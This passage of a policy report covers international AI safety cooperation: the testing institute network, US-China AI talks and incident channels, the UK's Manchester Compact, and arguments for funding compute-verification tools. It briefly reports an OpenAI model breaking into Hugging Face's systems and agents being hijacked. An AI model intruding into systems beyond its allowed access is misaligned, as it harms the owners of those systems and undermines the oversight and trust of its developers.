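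The United States has come closest to the joint testing that matters most for safety by working with Britain alone, outside the network. The two countries signed an agreement on AI safety in April 2024. That fall their institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They examined, among other things, how much the models could help with biology and cyberattacks, and published reports on both models. These were tests of frontier models on dangerous subjects, but they depended on the two companies' consent and on unusually close ties between the governments.

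### A new name and a written method

In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, hosted by CAISSI (then called CAISI). They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISSI had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

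The United States is still a member of the network. According to NIST's February 2026 *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, it participates to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and CAISI would also use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". CAISI's draft guide to running automated tests became one of the main sources for the network's first shared guidance, which members completed around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

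That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is the most practical thing the network has made. It covers tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions, and partly addresses the problem the pilot ran into. Under it, testers should always score replies in the same way but can vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. Two teams could follow this rule and still get different scores if one spent longer looking for good prompts, so testers who adjust their prompts as they go should record each change and its effect. Testers should also check the automatic grader against human judgments on a sample of replies.

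But the guidance excludes most of the tests that a government worried about catastrophe would want. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of whether a model helps a person do something difficult, such as laboratory work. A new testing company in Nairobi could use the guidance to compare two models' knowledge of chemistry, but would need other methods to find out whether either model made a chemical attack easier.

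The members have said that agents come next. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes essays by individual institutes on harder questions. In its essay, Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about how a test works while withholding weapons-related questions and ways around safeguards. That is a sensible compromise for publication, but it doesn't settle which of the ten members may see the withheld material. They would have to decide that to test dangerous abilities together.

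### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research, somewhat like the assessments that climate scientists write for governments. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, leads the writing, and more than 100 independent experts worked on the latest edition, published in February 2026. The British government supports the project, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat.

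The United States backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to Time. About 30 countries and international organizations backed the second edition, including China, Britain and the European Union. American researchers still contributed and American officials can still read the result, so the scientific loss is small, but the diplomatic loss may be larger. Governments that have endorsed the same summary of the evidence can start a negotiation from it, whereas Washington would now have to reopen the question of what the risks are.

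Later in February the United States also voted against approving the members of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved them 117 to 2, and Bengio became one of the panel's chairs.

### The summits

Four AI summits have each ended with a statement. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the one at Bletchley Park in England, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States signed again in Seoul in May 2024, where China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

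At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, which China and about 60 others signed. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, the United States joined China and more than 80 others in endorsing a mild declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at that summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

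Whether the United States signed a summit declaration is a poor guide to its part in joint technical work. CAISI stayed in the testing network after Washington refused to sign in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration did not commit the United States to any joint test. Governments started the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit and the testing network at the Seoul summit, and those projects mattered more than the declarations signed there.

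### The talks with China

American and Chinese officials first held government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

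That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a statement of principle with no provision for verification, which would be extremely hard because neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

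Under Trump, the officials who handle trade took over the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The arrangement helps because Bessent and his counterpart in the talks, Vice Premier He Lifeng, already meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could easily stop the AI talks too.

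Trump was less keen in public. That week he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of September 24, with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this with Bessent's work on a formal channel. Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said AI should always stay under human control.

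The two governments announced the results at the end of the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with a further exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House published nearly the same words, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

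Neither government defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face over the summer had instead entered a hospital's servers in Shanghai, American officials would have needed to know whether that counted, how soon to call, and which records would let the hospital find the intruder without exposing the model. They would also have had to convince the Chinese side that nobody in Washington had ordered the break-in. A phone line costs little, but engineers would have to help settle those details, which could take months.

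On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the first exchange on testing methods in these talks.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US,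 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's defense system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the stricter rule but probably not the looser one. Both countries have reasons to want such systems, so each could claim to be keeping the agreement while interpreting it differently.

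Bessent remains the most visible American official in the talks. He had predicted an exchange of testing methods, but his reported remarks after Shenzhen covered the military point, trade and chips, and did not mention one. Neither government has announced a technical working group on AI or a role for CAISI. The September announcements included no money for the dialogue or the channel. Engineers may be meeting privately, and unofficial groups of experts from both countries have discussed technical questions for years, but the official talks have not yet produced a shared test, a definition or a piece of software.

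The chip dispute has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Leaving chips off the agenda made it easier to agree on an incident channel, but that would be much harder in talks on verification, which would probably involve monitoring chips. Some people in the industry want the talks to cover verification, or even to produce an agreement to slow development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

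### Britain's Manchester Compact

In September 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On November 30 he named the plan the Manchester Compact and outlined what it would contain. Countries would agree that humans must be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, that developers should report incidents, and that independent experts should check systems for safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The compact is so far a proposal for a statement, with no agreed text, and Burnham's outline does not include a joint laboratory or a fund.

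Washington had made its general position known before Burnham spoke. On September 1, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) that the White House would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and a tight timetable among the compact's main obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement there.

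Washington might still accept the compact if Britain limits it to principles. Principles wouldn't require a new international body, and the United States already has voluntary versions of much of what the compact would cover. The White House accord with six AI companies calls for outside auditors, and the channel with China is for reporting incidents. The Trump administration also seems more willing to work with Britain directly than through a large group. Burnham told the United Nations that Britain was building an AI defense partnership with the United States, as Stan reported in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

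If the G20 can't agree, Britain could go ahead with a smaller coalition. That would avoid an American veto, but it would leave out the US government, which has the most influence over the leading developers. In July 2026 China launched an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Trump will host this year's G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December, before Britain's presidency, and expects to meet Xi there for the fourth time in 2026.

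## The case for federal funding that includes work with China

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to prepare in case AI development had to slow down, and to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the letter with statements from several signers. By a rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the number of signatures later passed 1,300.

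The signers wrote of "pacing" AI, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced systems improve, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their main worry was automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The letter names neither China nor a sum of money, and Fortune (2026) called it "notably careful and slightly vague". Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signers, wrote more specifically that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

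### The argument, step by step

Few supporters set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from what they have written, it runs as follows:

1. Some AI risks cross borders. "Models trained in one part of the world can be misused in another," 29 House Democrats wrote in a September letter, excerpted in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).
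2. No company or country gains enough from reducing these risks to pay the full cost. The employees wrote that each is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.
3. Countries will not sign or keep an agreement that nobody can check. Restraint makes sense "only if each side has sufficient confidence" that the other is also holding back, according to Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*.
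4. The tools for checking take years to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that the specific research problems were mostly getting "little to no work" as of early 2025.
5. So a government that may want an agreement later has to pay for the tools now. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated federal verification project for this reason, to preserve "the option" of turning from a race toward an agreement.

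China has to be part of the work because it would have to trust the tools, and because it is the only other country with companies close to the frontier. If Washington restrained only American developers, they would lose ground to Chinese ones.

### Why companies won't pay for it

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose a chip monitor would cost $100 million to develop and would spare each of ten AI companies $20 million in expected losses from accidents and hasty regulation. Together the companies would gain $200 million, twice the cost, but no company would build the monitor alone, because that would mean spending $100 million to gain $20 million.

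Slowing down presents a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. A company that slows down alone loses customers and doesn't make the world much safer, because its rivals keep going.

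A verification device is also a poor commercial product, because its main buyers would be the parties to an agreement that doesn't exist. Most of the known funding for one promising type of hardware came from philanthropy, including $4.1 million in grants in 2024, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

The argument that no one gains enough from a public good to pay for it is weaker for countries than for companies. The United States has most of the leading developers and would suffer a large part of any damage, and tens of millions of dollars is a tiny part of its budget. It could well gain enough to justify paying the whole bill. That strengthens the case for American funding, since Washington wouldn't have to wait for others to contribute, though it would still need Chinese engineers to test the result.

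*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, applies the same idea to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. It calls this research "an existentially important public good" that both countries should publish. If an American company finds a better way to control its models and keeps it secret, a Chinese company is more likely to release a model that nobody can control. The think tank therefore wants Americans to publish some safety methods even if China publishes nothing, partly because Chinese companies might build those methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere.

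It also claims that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage, but this is doubtful because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product. Companies therefore have some reason to pay for alignment research, but much less reason to pay for verification. There is a separate dispute over whether publishing would help China more than the United States.

### Paying for a choice one may never use

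Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wanted work to start at once on the capacity for an international agreement, even though he wrote, "Maybe we never need to use it." The reasoning is that having an option can be worth paying for even if one probably won't use it, a benefit economists call option value.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tools would cost $200 million. There is a 10% chance that a future president will urgently want an agreement with China and have no time to develop the tools, and having them ready would then prevent $20 billion in damage. The expected benefit of paying for them now is 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion. That is ten times the cost, even though there is a 90% chance that the tools would go unused.

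But the tools might not work, and China might refuse to sign. If the tools have a 30% chance of working and China has a 25% chance of agreeing, the expected benefit falls to $150 million, less than the program's $200 million cost. Building in stages can make the program worthwhile again. If the government first spends $20 million on prototypes, and spends the other $180 million only if they work, the expected cost is $20 million plus 30% of $180 million, or $74 million, about half the expected benefit.

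The answer depends mostly on the $20 billion figure. People who think AI could kill everyone would put it enormously higher, and even a very small chance of success would then justify the spending. Those who expect AI to remain manageable would put it close to zero. Both groups would lose less money with a staged program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with pilot programs, then having world-class experts attack the devices, and then manufacturing them.

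Waiting could also have some value. AI already speeds up engineering, so a device that takes four years to develop today might take one year in 2028. AI would help less with manufacturing, and least with persuading two suspicious governments to trust the same device.

The best historical example for this view is Project Vela, which the Defense Department's research agency began in 1959 to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Its first satellites went up in October 1963, days after a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and in space took effect. If Washington had waited for the treaty, it would have had no such satellites for years. But Vela is better evidence for building tools early than for building them with a rival, because its satellites observed from space and didn't need Soviet help. Satellites are less useful for monitoring AI, since they can detect a large data center but not what its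 chips are computing.

### What the supporters ask for

The Center for American Progress published its proposal on September 10, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It wanted American officials to begin the AI talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese side ask questions. They would then propose five things:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
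- a narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a phrase from a Chinese state television post about the talks
- a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety groups
- a joint declaration that both countries' alignment research should be public
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI

Later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The think tank does not request federal money, but the working group would need paid staff and some of the shared research would need laboratories.

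The House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on September 18. They wanted a dialogue with China to set red lines for AI safety, create a standing crisis channel, keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and bring American and Chinese researchers together. They argued that the two countries face "dangers that neither country can manage alone". Their published aims do not include funding either. But Democrats will control the House from January, and Gregory Meeks, the lead signer, would normally become chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. That committee can authorize State Department programs, though the money would have to come through the appropriations committees.

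The most detailed plan comes from the Institute for Progress, a research group that favors faster technological progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues chose measures that would cost little or still be useful if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. They also ruled out measures that would put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

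They write that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. They want the Commerce Department's testing center and industry to lead a consortium that would set goals, make grants and give researchers access to hardware. Access matters because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. DARPA would fund working prototypes, and NSF would fund the underlying science. The testing center would get at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

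One of their ideas is a competition in which each team would get a small data center and sign mock agreements with the others about how it may use its chips. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. National testing institutes could enter alongside companies.

China would play a fairly small part in this plan. American officials would use the existing dialogue to discuss which tools each side might accept, and the international network of testing institutes would work with China's equivalent on common methods. Nearly all the federal money would go to American agencies, companies and universities, while philanthropists could pay for the prizes. A member of Congress could support the plan without voting to send money to a Chinese laboratory.

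Fist and colleagues also address people who want AI to advance quickly. They argue that if inspectors can't distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, a frightened government can only stop all of it. Without better tools, they warn, pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it". In its full report, the Institute for Progress adds that a public backlash could produce crude measures such as a ban on new data centers.

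### Insurance, or the groundwork for a treaty

These three groups see funding or talks as a kind of insurance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants to use the tools as soon as possible. In its research agenda, MIRI favors building the technical and legal means to restrict AI worldwide, which it calls an "Off Switch", and then halting frontier development internationally.

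*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would have to give up its lead.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, shows how far this could go. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, 1% of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required a report. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building open to inspectors. Member countries would fund a new agency to enforce the rules through compulsory dues based on the United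 Nations scale, under which the United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget.

The Team Human campaign, led by online video creators, makes similar demands in simpler terms. Its petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown, tracking of AI chips and a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It does not request research funding. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

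Fist and colleagues could still consider the money well spent if nobody ever used the verification tools, as a homeowner does with fire insurance, but MIRI would consider the effort a failure. The notes to the draft treaty advise against small steps that merely "keep the option open" to stop AI research later, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

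Both camps need working devices, so they could support the same bill at first, but they would disagree once the devices worked. A government that wanted insurance could then keep a small team and a few tested designs, while one preparing for a treaty would need a registry of chips, a permanent inspectorate and new laws. An opponent of a treaty can reasonably worry that funding the smaller program will lead to funding the larger one. Fist and colleagues only partly answer this by proposing that officials set danger thresholds in advance and restrict AI research only if it crosses one.

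### Would the tools create the will to use them?

Some of the strongest evidence against the funding argument comes from treaty supporters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many ideal tools were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centers could often take their place. They put their hope in "significant political will". Scher and colleagues later judged that their agreement could work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but that the will to do so did not exist. If they are right, money for devices would address only the smaller obstacle, the technical one.

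The history of nuclear test bans is mixed. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections, which supports the claim that countries won't sign agreements they can't check. American agencies then spent decades improving the instruments that detect underground explosions. This weakened one objection to a complete ban, but the Senate still rejected such a ban in 1999.

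A reader who commented on the employees' letter doubted that it could change American policy, which the reader described as "very much not to cede control on important decisions to international bodies". The reader also compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence. China may be no more willing than the US to cooperate. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* warns that Beijing may see proposed deals as covert containment, and that it seems to prefer catching up in nuclear weapons to negotiating while it is behind.

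Fist and colleagues also want tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which could prevent negotiations if China refuses to negotiate while it is behind. They estimate that these controls could raise the American advantage over China in computing power from about 10 times to well over 100 times. They argue that a larger lead would give Washington more time and more bargaining power.

Supporters reply that political will can appear much faster than anyone can build a working device. The Trump administration went from opposing most AI regulation to restricting individual models within a few months. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down. After a serious accident, a president might want a deal within weeks. *The scramble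 getting in position to pace the frontier* lists questions the president would then ask, including whether China could be hiding large data centers. Without tools and people who know how to use them, advisers would have to guess at the answers.

They also point out that political will is missing partly because verification is lacking. On September 8, Bessent explained why the United States would not pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress admits that this could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change his mind or that nothing would. Reliable verification would show which is true, because officials could no longer refuse to pause on the ground that China might cheat.

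These replies are enough to defend a modest program. They show that the tools could save time and remove an excuse, but not that building them would make either government want an agreement. The case for funding them therefore depends on the chance that something else will make the governments want one, which is 10% in the example above.

### Talks as a cover for delay

Preparation can also let everyone look responsible while nothing changes. Companies could endorse the employees' letter without having to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the summer's break-ins, then largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing but added that the urgency "requires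 practical solutions".

Official talks are especially easy to prolong because people who can't discuss the same details can still agree to meet again. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls "a mismatch". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the current talks could also stall over each side's intentions or how much access to allow.

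The Center for American Progress sees "little downside" in serious talks, since neither side has to concede anything in advance. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also favors practical cooperation alongside competition. But talks would have a downside if people used them as a reason to delay legislation. A company that opposed the FRONTIER Act, for example, could tell Congress to wait until Washington and Beijing had agreed on common rules.

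Congress could reduce this risk by spending mainly on devices and tests, with deadlines, and only a little on meetings. Officials can call a dialogue productive for years, but a team in the proposed cheating competition either catches the cheat or doesn't. Congress could release money for each stage only after expert attackers had failed to defeat the previous stage's device.

Deadlines would not solve the problem that worries MIRI most. Wolfe noted in July that many experts thought runaway AI research plausible within two years. If they are right, a four-year program would finish too late, and the money would be better spent training inspectors to visit data centers and use existing methods.

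## The case for funding work with allies only

Some people who want Washington to fund joint technical work on AI would share it only with trusted countries. They see China as the rival the work should guard against, and they expect it to help American companies as well as make AI safer. An early version of this view came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. The commission argued in its 2021 final report that the United States could not match authoritarian rivals by acting alone. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* summarizes the report's position on this subject.

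### What allies add

The commercial argument starts with the cost of meeting different rules. Suppose a small American company sells software that reads X-rays in ten countries, and each country requires its own safety test at $300,000. The company pays $3 million, but would pay only $300,000 if all ten accepted one test. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* describes how such differences hurt small firms most, because large firms can absorb the cost. CSIS makes the same argument for frontier models and sees the network of government testing institutes as a place to agree on what "safe" means.

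A common standard lowers costs for every seller, though, including Chinese ones, and favors American products only where they are better. They may be better on security, since CAISI found DeepSeek's agents much easier to hijack than American ones, but a Chinese developer could fix the flaw and pass the same test. Brookings wanted to encourage China to take part in international standards bodies, partly to avoid separate sets of standards centered on China and the West. Market access is therefore a good reason to fund shared standards, but a weaker reason to exclude China from writing them.

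Allies also write rules that American companies have to follow. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and almost all of those developers are American. In 2024 the EU's AI Office had yet to write a code of practice for them, and CSIS expected it might borrow from the testing network, in which American officials took part. By the time the EU published the code in July 2025, the network had produced little about frontier risks that the office could have borrowed.

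The Trump administration has since tried to influence other countries' rules more directly. In June 2026 it persuaded nearly three dozen countries to sign a declaration favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration may help American exporters, but it doesn't create a common test for them to pass.

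Joint research with allies also brings people and data. A medical model trained mostly on American patients may work badly in Japan or Kenya, and privacy rules often stop hospitals from sending their records abroad. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 Stanford proposal by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, cites a study of papers from 2010 to 2019 in which international work was more often highly cited, most of all when authors came from four or more countries. This doesn't prove that foreign partners improve research, because strong teams attract partners and authors in four countries have more colleagues who might cite them. The case for foreign testers is stronger, because safeguards worked less well in some languages in the network's own tests.

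The clearest reason to prefer allies is the need to share secrets, since the United States already has close intelligence ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But that group leaves out France, Japan and Kenya, which belong to the testing network. A program limited to countries that can share secrets would lose access to many of the languages, patients and markets that make allied work attractive, so Washington would probably need a small classified program and a larger open one.

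### The coalition proposed in 2021

The commission wanted the State Department to lead an Emerging Technology Coalition of democracies. Members would coordinate in seven areas, including technical standards, joint research, data sharing, export controls and training for AI workers. They would also pay for digital infrastructure in poorer countries to give them an alternative to Chinese suppliers.

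The commission's budget gave priority to development finance, foreign aid and digital projects abroad. The items for the international program in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* add up to about $1.7 billion a year, and more than $1.6 billion of that was for these three areas. Running the coalition and some related State Department programs would have cost $5.5 million. The commission called all of its figures initial estimates.

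No administration created a coalition by that name. President Biden divided the work among several smaller arrangements, such as a US-EU trade and technology council that last met under him in April 2024. The commission closed in 2021, and in 2022 the State Department opened a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy, roughly as the commission had asked.

### A shared research institute

The commission also proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States. It estimated the cost at $12.15 million a year from fiscal 2022 to 2027, with $10 million for research and staff, $2 million for infrastructure and $150,000 for administration. A shared cloud computing system for the members would cost another $11.3 million.

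Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed plan. An American university would host the institute, with NSF as lead sponsor. A government could join by signing a founding agreement and contributing money, on a sliding scale that also counted equipment, data and staff. Zhang and colleagues wanted to choose members for their commitment to the institute's values, even if they had little expertise in its first projects. They named nine countries with suitable ties: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

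Member governments would set broad priorities and decide whom else to admit, and the United States would pick the chair, at least at first. An independent academic committee would choose the projects, so a minister could push for more work on medical AI but could not direct a grant to a favored laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues compared three legal forms for the institute:

| Form | Existing example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
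|---|---|---|---|
| Research center under an NSF agreement | National AI research institutes, up to $4 million a year each | Quick to set up; foreign researchers can join easily | Small budgets |
| Federally funded research and development center | SLAC, a physics laboratory with $1.73 billion over five years | Large, stable funding | Slow to set up; serves the US government first |
| Foundation with an endowment | US-Israel Binational Science Foundation | Lives mainly on investment income; low overhead | Less US control; income can fall behind costs |

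They recommended the first form, with an endowment to be considered later.

Congress did not create the institute. Zhang and colleagues had hoped to build on a smaller project, an American and British prize for privacy-protecting technology, which went ahead, with winners announced in 2023. ChatGPT appeared six months after the Stanford proposal, and governments then put their effort into institutes for testing AI.

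The plan would need a lot of revision today. Its $2 million a year for infrastructure would not buy one full rack of advanced AI servers. Zhang and colleagues also expected most of the research to be unclassified. That suits work on medical data or interpretability (the study of how models work internally), but not tests of whether a model can help build a weapon. The membership rule and the independent committee would still be useful, because the testing network has no budget of its own and no written process for choosing projects.

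In 2024, CSIS suggested a cheaper route of giving that network specific goals, deadlines, a leadership structure and perhaps shared testing platforms. Members have so far acted on only some of these suggestions.

### Chips, ports and exports

Pax Silica is the closest current equivalent to the 2021 coalition. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to protect the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan by its second summit in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says that Washington chose members more for what they can supply than for how closely they are allied, and that at least three have pledged money. The pledges suggest that partners will pay for joint projects that benefit them.

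Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said aligned countries could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", China's program to build infrastructure abroad. Members also pledged joint research and development, but Bean found few tangible results. Critics complain that the commitments aren't binding and that Canada and Mexico aren't members.

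The federal money so far is for logistics. In August 2026 the State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) offered about three awards of $1 million to $50 million each for a system to verify the origin of cargo in the AI supply chain. Bean writes that the project involves a request to Congress for $50 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the $50 million ceiling on each award. The pilot will start in Panama. The project would not test models, though Bean notes that the tracking could help enforce controls on AI chips. Inspectors checking compliance with an agreement could use the same records.

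The administration's other main effort with allies is the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls American SI Exports. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The department wants the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values", in the words of a senior official quoted by the International Trade Administration. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

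Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the program's start as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages abroad, and that packages selected by buyers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals.

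In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the program as economic statecraft, not merely approve deals that companies would make anyway. Salesforce, which is in one of the 33 groups, is a fair example. It says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

The program could support joint testing if the Commerce Department required each package to pass a test that American and foreign institutes had developed together. A buyer in Seoul would then have evidence from its own government that the product was secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* points out that the administration's AI Action Plan already makes the department responsible for model evaluation, international standards and AI exports. The new laboratory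 it proposes within the department would be American, but it could do the department's share of joint tests.

### A joint laboratory to build AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by the research group Forethought, describes a far more ambitious design, in which the United States and its allies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

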